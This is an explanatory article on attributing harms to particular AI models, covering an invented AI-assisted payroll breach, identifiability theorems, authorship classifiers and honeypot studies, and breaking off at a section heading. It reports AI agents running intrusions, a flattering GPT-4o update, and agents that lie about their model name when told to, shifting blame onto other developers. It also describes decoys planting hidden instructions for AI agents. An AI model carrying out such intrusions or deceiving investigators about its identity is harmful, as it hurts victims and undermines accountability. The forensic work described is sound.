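# Attributing real-world harms to a particular AI model or developer

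## What it means to attribute a harm to a model

Attributing a harm to an AI model means identifying, with a stated degree of confidence, which model played a part in a harmful event and which developer made it. Insurers, regulators, courts and developers may need such a finding after a fraud, a computer intrusion or a physical attack. The methods come partly from digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, and partly from the practice of working out who was behind a cyberattack. AI makes both harder because millions of people can use the same model, and anyone can keep and alter a private copy of some models.

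In an invented case, a payroll company discovers in March that someone has copied the bank details of 40,000 people. The intruder used two AI tools together, as real attackers do. One, a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, drafted an email that persuaded an accountant to hand over a password. The other was a model that the intruder had downloaded and ran on a rented server, inside a program that let it issue commands. Overnight it searched 3,000 machines on the company's network, found the database and copied it out. The investigators start with only the email, a record of commands that arrived faster than people type, and a script that the intruder forgot to delete.

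They face five questions:

1. Did the intruder use AI at all?
2. Which model, or models?
3. Which version, copy or deployment of the model?
4. How much did it change the outcome?
5. Who answers for the harm?

A headline like "Chatbot behind payroll breach" seems to answer all five questions at once. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) criticize current practice for conflating what occurred, what caused it and who is answerable, although each needs its own standard of evidence. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings, with little human supervision.) The confusion is worse with AI tools because establishing what occurred already includes the problem of identifying which model was involved.

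### The model and the software around it

Rapid commands in the middle of the night suggest that an attacker used AI, but a person running an ordinary script can leave the same record. A well-written email is even weaker evidence of AI use. Overall trends are also hard to attribute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", since a rise in attacks may come from AI assistance or from something unrelated.

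Suppose the forgotten script shows that an AI was used, because it contains a page of plain English telling an assistant to look for payroll records. That page still wouldn't identify the model, since the same instructions would work with dozens of models.

Strictly speaking, a model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. It cannot log in to anything without a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. Bengio and colleagues call this software scaffolding. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives an example from the documentation of a commercial coding tool, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

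Investigators trying to identify the model mostly see the model and its harness working together. The order of the commands, the retries and the file names may depend as much on the harness as on the model, and a different model in the same harness could leave similar traces. A competent intrusion also does not by itself imply a top model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) analyzed coding harnesses component by component and tested them with ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on three benchmarks. It found that good harnesses raised performance mainly by structuring tool use and regulating how the agent explored, rather than through a better model alone.

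The harness can also cause a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats incidents as the end of a chain of causes. In one of its examples, an agent fails to fix a bug because its harness did not pass it all the error messages. Blaming the model for that failure would be a mistake, even if everyone agreed on which model was involved.

### Versions, copies and deployments

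The same product name can refer to different systems at different times. The payroll intruder's chatbot is a hosted model, which means it runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can keep records of use and change the model at any time. Ezell and colleagues recall that on April 25, 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The next month, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, the standing instruction that comes before each conversation, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa when users had asked about something else. Both products kept their names, although the first change was to the model itself and the second was to its deployment, the particular setting in which the model runs.

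Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that when providers update models without notice, outside investigators can't reproduce results. They list model-version attestation, a trustworthy record of which version was running, as an open problem. If the payroll company's experts test the chatbot in May to reconstruct the incident, they may be testing a different version from the one that wrote the email in March.

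The second tool is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take such a model down but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, and that attackers who rely on one can move their AI use entirely offline. People also make derived models from what they download. They fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), merge it with another, compress it to fit on cheaper hardware, or train a new model on its outputs (distillation). If a stranger had fine-tuned the intruder's copy to stop it refusing requests, an expert might recognise the model family but not know which of many altered copies the intruder used, or who altered it.

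An investigator's conclusions depend heavily on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box access (weights and training data), grey-box access (logs, prompts and records of tool use) and black-box access (inputs and outputs only). Their running example is an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can correlate its logs but cannot inspect the model itself. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with only the outputs has to infer the cause from experiments, so its conclusion is weaker.

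In the payroll case, the chatbot's provider can look up the account, the date and perhaps the version, but only the intruder ever held a full record of how the downloaded model was used. Investigators could therefore learn a lot about the chatbot, which wrote one email, but almost nothing about the downloaded model, which emptied the database.

### What the model changed

Causal contribution is how much the model's use changed the chance or size of the harm. Estimating it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, which logs don't record. The provider's records might prove that its chatbot wrote the email, but if the intruder had already written a hundred such emails by hand, the chatbot only saved ten minutes of work. Researchers call the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it "uplift", and in this case the uplift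 would be close to zero.

Substitutes make the comparison harder. Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. Sardianos and colleagues describe how this but-for test can be defeated by spreading an act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause, which they call attribution laundering. The same can happen with two tools without anyone planning it. Suppose the breach has a 90% chance of success with both tools, 80% with only one, because either can take over most of the other's work, and 20% with neither. Losing one tool then lowers the chance by only 10 percentage points, even though losing both lowers it by 70.

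Sardianos and colleagues put a number on this gap. Write v for the drop in the probability of harm when something is removed. Their measure is the drop from removing everything, minus the sum of the drops from removing each member alone, divided by the drop from removing everything:

ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all)

For the payroll breach, that gives (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 0.71. A value near 1 means that the combination caused the damage and no single member was decisive. The measure is designed for cases where a tamper-resistant recorder has captured every agent's actions, so that investigators can replay the episode with one agent missing. The payroll company can't do this because it has only a script and an email.

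Some rules require a causal link between an AI system and a harm but don't specify how much the system must have contributed. For example, the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes such as a death or serious harm to property.

### Who answers for it

Several parties can be responsible for a harm, and the terms for them are easily confused. The developer builds the model. In ordinary technical usage, the provider is the company whose servers run the model, often the developer but sometimes a cloud firm that hosts other companies' models. The AI Act instead defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for money. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system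 under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, that definition might make a professional criminal the deployer of a downloaded model, which would not help victims get compensation.

The same company develops and provides the chatbot. With the downloaded model, the original developer, the stranger who fine-tuned it and the intruder who ran it are separate parties. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Identifying exactly which copy the intruder used would not settle that question.

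Identifying the model is also separate from identifying the attacker. Cyber investigators have long made a similar distinction. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), separates attribution to a machine, to the human at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the facility that was attacked. Tracing the traffic to Karen's machine is progress, but it doesn't show who was typing.

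A model is in some ways like Karen's computer, since the attack passed through both. Police could convict the payroll intruder without learning which models were on the rented server, and experts could identify both models while the intruder stays free. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) starts from the agent and describes the missing link as the inability to connect its harmful behaviour to the operator controlling it. But Karen did nothing and owes nothing, whereas a developer chose what its model would agree to do and may have made promises about it.

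### If-then commitments and triggers

Some of those promises are conditional. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form. If a model has capability X, its developer must already have safeguards Y working, and will hold back release or further development until it does. The condition after the "if" is the trigger, which the primer calls a tripwire. In its example, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get such help from it.

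Nobody has to attribute anything for that trigger to work, since the developer can test the model before any harm occurs. A trigger based on an event does require attribution. Suppose the chatbot's developer had promised to suspend a feature if its model contributed materially to a breach affecting more than 10,000 people. The promise would take effect only after someone established which model the intruder used and how much it mattered. The developer could reply, perhaps honestly, that the email was trivial. If the original developer of the downloaded model had made the same promise, it could reply that the altered copy was no longer its model. Neither promise would then take effect, even though AI did a great deal to bring about the breach.

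### Degrees of confidence

Attribution does not require certainty. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes the attribution of computer intrusions as a way of minimising uncertainty, contrary to the common view that a case can either be solved or not. Investigators work on several levels: how the intruders got in, what the overall operation looked like, and who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from the first level to the last, because investigators can establish how an intrusion happened from forensic traces but need hypotheses and judgement to work out why. How well they do this depends on their resources, the time they have and the adversary's skill. Rid and Buchanan therefore wanted governments and security firms to state findings in words of estimative probability, as intelligence analysts do.

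Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges, also wrote a later program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules and few people had access to that code. Code that every criminal reuses can't identify who is responsible. A popular AI model is like that common code, so finding out that the payroll intruder used a famous chatbot barely narrows the list of suspects.

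Another part of Rid and Buchanan's advice applies less well to models. They put great weight on sources beyond the forensic traces, such as intercepted calls, informants and the political context. Those sources help to identify a government, which has motives and a history. A model has neither, so unless someone intercepts the intruder talking about tools, investigators have to rely on technical evidence and the provider's records.

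For models, four grades of confidence are enough:

- **Ruled out:** the evidence is incompatible with the claim. A model that first existed in June did not take part in a breach in March. Failing to find traces is much weaker, and Sardianos and colleagues insist that a bounded search that finds no cause is "never exoneration".
- **Possible:** the evidence fits the claim, and fits rival explanations about as well.
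- **Probable:** the claim is more likely than not, but at least one serious rival remains.
- **Established:** independent lines of evidence agree, and the finding would survive a challenge from a party with good reason to contest it.

Each question gets its own grade. Who answers for the harm is partly a matter of law, so evidence alone cannot grade it. For the others, a fair assessment of the payroll breach, after the chatbot's provider has opened its records, might look like this:

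| Claim | Hosted chatbot | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used AI for this step | Established: the provider's log contains the email | Probable: the script addresses an assistant, and the commands came very fast |
| It was this particular model | Established: the log belongs to that model's service | Possible: several model families fit |
| It was this version or copy | Probable: the provider updated the model that same week | Possible at best |
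| It made a material difference | Possible: the intruder may write good emails unaided | Probable: one person could hardly search 3,000 machines in a night |

The downloaded tool probably mattered, yet nobody can say what it was. For the chatbot it is the reverse.

Confidence also falls when a conclusion depends on several graded claims all being true. Suppose each of the four claims in a column has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. So even though each step is probable, the claim that a trigger would need, that this version of this model made a material difference, is more likely false than true.

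## Theoretical limits on naming the source model

In the payroll breach, investigators had little evidence about the downloaded model beyond its output, a night's worth of commands. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian and Telle (2024) proved that even unlimited output isn't enough to name a model if fine-tuned models overlap in a certain way. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) published a longer version under the same title in the journal *PLOS Complex Systems*, adding a second impossibility result and an estimate of how fast the number of candidate models grows. The proofs hold, but they support a narrower claim than the 2026 paper's description of attribution in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data".

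### Models as languages

In computer science, a language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Cebrian and Telle define a model's language as the set of all strings the model has a non-zero chance of producing. Finding the source of a text then resembles the problem of how a learner can work out a language from examples alone, which E. Mark Gold posed in 1967 with children learning to speak in mind.

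Gold's learner is given a set of possible languages. It receives strings from one of them, one at a time and in any order, and every string in the language eventually appears. It gets no examples of strings outside the language and no feedback on its guesses. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct, though it may be unable to tell when it has reached that point. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection without knowing which intersection is the last. A collection of languages is identifiable if a single learner can succeed on every language in it, whatever the order of the strings.

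A one-letter alphabet is enough to show how this can fail. Let L₃ contain all strings of up to three x's, L₄ all strings of up to four, and so on for every number. Let L∞ contain strings of x's of any length. Suppose the sample so far is x, xxx and xx. It fits both L₃ and L∞. More data won't settle the matter, because any finite sample whose longest string has k letters fits both L_k and L∞.

A cautious learner could always guess the smallest language that fits. It would succeed on L₃, but if the true language were L∞, longer strings would keep arriving and it would revise its guess forever. A bolder learner might switch to L∞ after a hundred revisions. If the true language were L₂₀₀, it would then be wrong forever, since every string in L₂₀₀ is also in L∞.

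In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections have this problem. As Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, restate her condition, every language L in the collection needs a finite "tell-tale" set T of its own strings, such that no language in the collection contains T while being strictly smaller than L:

for every L there is a finite T ⊆ L such that no L′ in the collection satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

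L₃ meets the condition, with the single string xxx as its tell-tale, because none of the smaller languages contains xxx. L∞ doesn't, because any finite set of its strings also fits inside some L_k. (The 2024 preprint words the condition too strictly, as if no other language at all could contain the tell-tale set, but the proof uses only the correct version.)

### What the theorem assumes about fine-tuning

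Cebrian and Telle replace L∞ with a base model, which they assume has infinitely many possible outputs. They also assume that, for any finite set of those outputs, someone could fine-tune the base model so that it still produces the whole set but no longer everything it could before. Any text that investigators collect could then have come from the base model or from one of its fine-tuned versions. This collection of models fails Angluin's condition, so no method can identify every model in it.

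Taken literally, the assumption is demanding, though they call it mild. A standard language model gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) a nonzero probability, unless the software running it discards the unlikely ones. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities but normally leaves none at zero. So without a cut-off, the base model and its fine-tuned versions all have the same language, rather than the strictly nested languages the proof needs.

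Real systems limit the length of their answers, so their languages are finite. A finite language always meets Angluin's condition because it can serve as its own tell-tale set. This makes it possible in theory to identify the source model, but it doesn't help in practice because investigators might have to collect every text the model could produce.

The second impossibility result covers models that share a language. Cebrian and colleagues construct two models that can each produce any non-empty string of x's but do so with different frequencies. The first produces a string of even length half the time, and the second does so one time in six. Gold's rules allow the strings to arrive in any order, regardless of how often a model would produce them. Someone could therefore present x, xx, xxx and so on in order of length, and the sequence would be the same for both models. Together, the results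 look like this:

| | Only the set of possible outputs matters | Models also have output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Finite list of candidates** | Identifiable | Can fail, even with two models |
| **Infinite list of candidates** | Can fail | Can fail |

The bottom row is marked "can fail" because an infinite list of candidates doesn't always prevent identification. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that an infinite collection of languages is trivially identifiable if no two of them share a sentence. Failure depends on how the languages nest, so Cebrian and Telle go too far when they conclude that no general method can work once the number of candidate models is unbounded.

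Even the favourable cell in the table is less useful to an investigator than it looks, because it doesn't limit how many examples identification may take. Johnson shows that even with only two languages, if they share some strings, no fixed number of examples is always enough to tell them apart, since all the examples might be shared strings. The payroll intruder's email to the accountant was almost certainly a string that any capable chatbot could have produced.

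### Counting the candidates

To see how many models an investigator might have to consider, Cebrian and Telle used Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalogue that listed 359 models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. They counted the models that people could make by fine-tuning each open model on the datasets in the catalogue. With C closed models, O open models and D datasets, and at most one dataset per fine-tuned model, the number of candidates is

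N = C + O(1 + D)

With 112 datasets, each open model has 113 possible versions, including the original. That number rises to 6,329 if people can combine up to two datasets, and to 234,249 with up to three. With at most one dataset per version, the total across all open models rose from around ten in 2019 to more than 30,000 by 2025.

Cebrian and Telle fitted exponential curves to these totals. Under the one-dataset rule, the number of candidates grew at a rate of 1.39 a year, doubling every 0.5 years (ln 2 / 1.39) and increasing about fourfold a year. With up to three datasets, the rate was 2.51, so the number doubled every 0.28 years and increased roughly twelvefold a year.

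These are counts of possible pairs of open models and datasets, and nobody has trained most of the models those pairs would produce. Multiplying the two numbers also makes the growth look dramatic. If open models and datasets each doubled in a year, the number of pairs would quadruple. But the catalogue can't include an intruder's private data, so the true source might not be among the 30,000.

Attribution gets harder only slowly as the number of candidate models grows. Each doubling adds one bit to the information needed, or one more well-chosen yes-or-no question, so 15 such questions are enough to single out one candidate among 30,000. The hard part is finding questions that distinguish two near-identical versions of the same model.

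Likelihoods are one way to ask. An investigator runs the suspicious text through each candidate, records the probability it gives to each successive token, and multiplies these together. The candidate with the highest result explains the text best. Cebrian and Telle estimate the cost by assuming one arithmetic operation per parameter per token, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They put the combined size of the models in the catalogue at about 22 trillion parameters. On Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the comparison would take:

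- about 1.3 seconds for one text of 100,000 tokens
- 3.6 hours for 10,000 such texts, which they treat as a day's workload
- about 200 years for everything that people in the United States generate with AI in a year.

In the 2024 preprint, the first figure was around eight minutes. Either time is short enough for a single investigation. The 200-year figure is for monitoring a whole country, which a breach investigation doesn't require. Scaling up the 1.3-second figure suggests that 30,000 candidates of average size would take less than two minutes.

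Investigators lack the models themselves. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, the intruder's altered copy is on a rented server, and most of the hypothetical versions don't exist. The likelihood of a text also depends on the prompt, which investigators often don't have. A text that looks improbable on its own may be what a model would write when given the right instructions.

### What changes when the samples are random

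The best replies to the impossibility claim predate it. Gold's rules let an adversary choose the order of the examples and hide how often each one occurs. But if the outputs are random draws from the model, their frequencies are evidence of which model produced them. Cebrian and Telle accept that these frequencies would eventually distinguish their two one-letter models, yet they still conclude that models whose outputs overlap everywhere are indistinguishable in principle, which is true only under Gold's rules.

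Ten random outputs are often enough to tell the two models apart. A string of even length is three times as likely to come from the first model as from the second (1/2 against 1/6), while a string of odd length is only 0.6 times as likely (1/2 against 5/6). If six of the ten strings have even length, the evidence favours the first model by 3⁶ × 0.6⁴, or about 94 to 1. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the first is now about 99% likely to be the source, which easily meets the standard for "probable" but isn't certainty.

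Vitányi and Chater proved a much more general result. If the source is one of a list of probability distributions that a computer can calculate, and a computer can generate the list, which may be infinite, then their algorithm can identify the source from independent random samples. With probability 1, it eventually settles on the right distribution and stays there. The only candidates it can't tell apart are those with identical distributions, which no amount of output could distinguish. Vitányi and Chater can't say how many samples the algorithm needs. They also proved a weaker result for samples that depend on one another, as an agent's successive commands do. In that case the algorithm finds a process that fits the data, but it may not be the one that produced them, because several processes may fit.

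*Unsupervised Language Acquisition* reviews an earlier proof, from Horning's doctoral thesis, that a learner can identify grammars whose rules carry probabilities, again with probability 1. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) designed a learner for cases where it can calculate a minimum probability for each string in each language, so a string's absence counts as evidence. Suppose a model with language L∞ writes more than three x's at least a tenth of the time. The chance that it would produce 100 outputs without doing so once is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Under Gold's rules, L∞ could not be ruled out however many outputs appeared without more than three x's.

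But random sampling doesn't make identification possible in every case. *On the Limits of Language Generation (2024)* strengthens a result that Angluin proved in 1988. If a collection fails her condition, for any learner there is some language, and some distribution over its strings, on which the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of making wrong guesses forever. This is compatible with Vitányi and Chater's theorem because their learner chooses from a list of exact distributions, whereas here each language may come with any distribution. An investigator who can run the suspect models and measure their output is closer to Vitányi and Chater's setting, while one dealing with a private fine-tuned copy that nobody else has seen is closer to Angluin's.

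Johnson argues that the worst case tells us little about children, and compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, a result that causes no trouble for real calculators. The worst case is a greater concern with attackers, who, unlike parents, have reasons to mislead. They can edit a model's text or leave only a few scraps of it, and Cebrian and Telle stress that investigators may have just one snippet. Still, an attacker who runs an agent on 3,000 machines overnight has probably not checked every command it leaves behind.

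### Settling for a short list

Investigators can also accept a list of candidates instead of a single name. Charikar and colleagues let the learner submit a list of guesses each time, and the learner succeeds if, from some point on, the list always includes the right answer. For the one-letter languages, two guesses are enough: L∞ and the L_k that matches the longest string seen so far. In general, a list of n guesses works exactly when the collection can be split into n parts, each identifiable with one guess. For some collections, no finite list is long enough.

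A list of two candidate models could be very useful to an investigator, who can then seek records from both companies. It might also settle who built the original model. The theorem about fine-tuning concerns a base model and its own fine-tuned versions, so an investigator who can't tell these apart may still be able to recognise the family.

A short list of candidates may omit the true source, which is known as the open-set problem. In the ten-string example, a third model that produces even-length strings 60% of the time would explain the sample slightly better than the first model does. The odds of 94 to 1 compare only the two listed models, so they would be the same whether or not the third existed. Experiments are needed to measure how often real classifiers make this kind of mistake.

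Outsiders can sometimes identify the probable source from output alone. In January 2024, a robocall with a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Cebrian and Telle recount that analysts at the voice-security company Pindrop and at UC Berkeley traced artefacts in the audio to ElevenLabs' tools. ElevenLabs said it couldn't comment on specific incidents, which Cebrian and Telle read as a hint that it couldn't confirm or deny authorship at the time.

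### Evidence from outside the text

The theorems apply only to evidence from outputs. Cebrian and Telle recommend usage logs, cryptographic signatures, watermarks and tighter limits on which models are available, because each either adds information that the text lacks or rules out candidate models. In the payroll case, the chatbot's provider could find the email in its records, regardless of how many other models might have written the same words.

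The downloaded model had no such provider. But if police seized the rented server, they could compare its weights with published releases. If someone had altered the weights, ancestry tests might still show which model they came from. Without the server or another record, the investigators would have to rely on the commands, and they could not assume that the intruder's model was among those they could compare.

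## Identifying a model from its output and behaviour

The impossibility results describe the worst case. To find out how often identification works on ordinary, unwatermarked output, researchers train a classifier on many texts from each candidate model, labelled by source, and test it on texts it hasn't seen. These classifiers are very accurate when the list of candidates is short. They are much less accurate when the true source is a newer version of a listed model or isn't on the list, and either may well be the case after a real attack.

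### Text and code from a known list

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to identify which of five chat models had written a response. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

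Much of the signal is in the choice of words. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words in each response, but it dropped to 39.1% when they shuffled the letters. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps identify a model. The classifier was right 73.1% of the time when the researchers replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only the headings, lists and bold type. A plain email has no such layout, but that may not matter much. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in plain text, accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

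Models that share most of their training are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where guessing would get 25%.

Program code can also help identify the model that wrote it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 task templates, such as sorting a list of a given length, and varied the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each solved every task in C, producing 32,000 programs. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier was right 95.4% of the time when choosing among five models, and 97.6% of the time when choosing between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which come from the same company.

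Comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores, were the strongest cue. Without them, one of the simpler classifiers fell from 92.7% to 85.5% accuracy at telling five models apart. An attacker can strip comments from a script in seconds. The test was also fairly easy, because each model had solved about 13 variants of every template, so many test programs probably resembled training programs. Bisztray and colleagues also tried some new tasks, and the classifier still distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with near-total confidence. They didn't test disguised code, other programming languages or models outside the candidate list.

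### Newer versions

Companies replace their models every few months, so a classifier will often be given text from a version that didn't exist when the classifier was trained. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training classifiers on one version from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and testing them on three later versions of each. The classifiers only had to identify the family. The texts were 90 to 220 words long, about the length of the payroll intruder's email.

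Ko and colleagues compared their method, ATLAS, with Sun and colleagues' method retrained on the new texts. ATLAS adapts one open language model into five versions, each imitating the writing of one model family. It then compares likelihoods as in the previous section, but uses these versions instead of the real models.

Adding up the likelihoods would let a few odd words decide the matter, so ATLAS limits what any one token can contribute. In its simplest form, the score of family k on a token is

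r_k = the product, over every other family j, of min(p_k / p_j, 1)

where p is the probability that each imitation gives the token. If three families give it probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.125. The top score would still be 1 if the first family's probability were a thousand times the others'. ATLAS averages the scores over the whole text and picks the family with the highest average.

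| What differs from the training texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Subject matter and instructions | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Model version | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

With both changes, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of the Gemini texts and 24.2% of the GPT texts to Claude, while still identifying more than 92% of Claude's own texts correctly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, would therefore be blamed for many texts that other companies' models wrote.

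### Sources missing from the list

A classifier limited to a fixed list of models will attribute text to one of them even when the true source is not on the list. Sun and colleagues showed this by leaving out one model at a time. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

Classifiers often misattribute text from unfamiliar models even when they are allowed to answer "none of these" at low confidence. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Wrote the Book?*, using 325 books by ten models, with an average length of 49,000 words. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sources and wrong names. With plenty of training data, four established methods scored 0.94 to 0.96 on books by known models. The same methods scored 0.28 to 0.49 on books by a model they had never seen, where they should have rejected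 every candidate. The best variant of the researchers' own method reached 0.58, but they regard texts shorter than 10,000 tokens as an open problem for it, and an email is far shorter than that.

Some errors are also systematic. Ko and colleagues took six models trained on outputs of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and ran a version of ATLAS that covered only those three families. Depending on the model, it attributed 63% to 94% of the texts to the family that had supplied the training outputs. If the payroll intruder's downloaded model had been trained on Claude's outputs, a classifier could identify Anthropic as the source even though Claude was not used in the breach.

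Images are also hard to attribute when they come from a generator the classifier wasn't trained to recognise. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) reports that most earlier work on this problem used GANs, an older type of generator that is easier to attribute than current commercial systems. Some methods add an "unknown" category, which avoids confident mistakes but doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing unfamiliar generators from familiar ones. The paper therefore proposes also training on unlabelled images collected from the internet.

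Investigators can also try to identify only the model's family. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written code, includes a task in which the classifier names only the family, on the grounds that naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows.

### Edited and mixed text

People rarely send a chatbot's draft unedited. Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the responses before classifying them. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases and 91.8% on translations into Chinese, but 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. The results show that a signal survives rewriting, but they overstate how well the method would work in an investigation, because the researchers retrained the classifier on text that the same model had rewritten in the same way. An investigator who doesn't know how an intruder edited an email can't train a classifier on matching edits.

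Mixed authorship reduces accuracy more. In one test by Ko and colleagues, one of seven models had revised and continued each human writer's text. ATLAS identified the right model 41.9% of the time and Sun and colleagues' method 28.6%, against about 14% for guessing. Both methods give a single answer for the whole text. If the payroll intruder wrote half of the email and the chatbot the other half, it would be more useful to identify the chatbot's sentences, which Ko and colleagues leave for future work.

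### Questioning a live system

Investigators sometimes find the suspicious system still running, for instance as a chatbot on a fraudulent website. They can then question it with prompts they choose, which is called active identification. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that identifies the model behind an application from as few as eight questions. The tool told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, without access to the application's standing instructions or settings.

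Asking a model its name is unreliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and several other models also gave the names of better-known ones. The LLMmap tool uses questions that different models answer very differently, but that the same model answers in much the same way whatever its instructions. For example, answers about the size of the training data are often false, but they tend to differ between model versions. The tool also includes questions that reveal little on their own, because together they separate models that answer the stronger questions similarly. A classifier then processes all the questions and answers at once.

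A second version of the tool stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models. But someone must query the system before its operator switches it off or changes the model. The payroll intruder's downloaded model was never open to queries from outsiders, and the server may be gone.

### Decoys for attacking agents

Defenders can't question an attacker's agent, but they control the machines it attacks. They can set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks worth breaking into, and put things in it that an AI agent and a person will respond to differently. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research placed honeypots on the public internet to observe AI-driven attackers. The honeypots contained hidden instructions addressed to a language model, which a human intruder would have no reason to follow.

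Newer agents often recognise instructions hidden in a decoy to make them reveal their model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a published version of such an instruction. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its model's real name, and every agent remarked during the attack that someone was trying to manipulate it.

The researchers had more success when they required the agent to name its model on a form. One of their decoys offers passwords and keys for electrical substations. To open a session, the agent must fill in a field stating which model it runs on. To get the keys, it must then write short texts, such as an entry for an operator's log, which give the researchers a writing sample.

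Researchers tested 15 models, mostly in three common harnesses, on seven kinds of attack. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name for itself, most often that of a model no longer in service. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name of an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore took the first properly formed name that wasn't on a list of known false ones, which was correct in 89% of runs. A classifier using only the writing identified the model in 45% to 54% of runs when it had trained on similar attacks, and in as few as 36% when the type of attack was new to it. Using the name when there was one and the writing otherwise identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs.

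The writing classifier scored only three or four percentage points lower when the harness was unfamiliar. The harness seems to obscure a model's writing less than one might expect, at least in free text rather than commands.

Another decoy identified the harness itself from how it handled the decoy's responses. Some harnesses hide passwords before the model can read them, each in its own way, so a shortened password that comes back in a later request points to the harness that shortened it. The decoy also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness gave up. Using rules written beforehand, the researchers picked the correct harness from four in 92% of runs.

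These results depend heavily on agents not being told to hide their identity. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% for identification by name, but only from 81% to 77% for identification by writing. The researchers suggest ignoring any name for which they have no writing samples, which brought the combined accuracy back up to 79%. But all the false names in their test belonged to models outside their collection. An attacker who used the name of a model in the collection would get past this check and also direct the blame at another developer.

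The payroll company had only a record of commands, with no decoys. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that works from such records. It identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but the test used only seven candidates, one model per family, and a single attack scenario. A closed list of candidates like this one also made the text classifiers look very accurate.

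### What a positive result is worth

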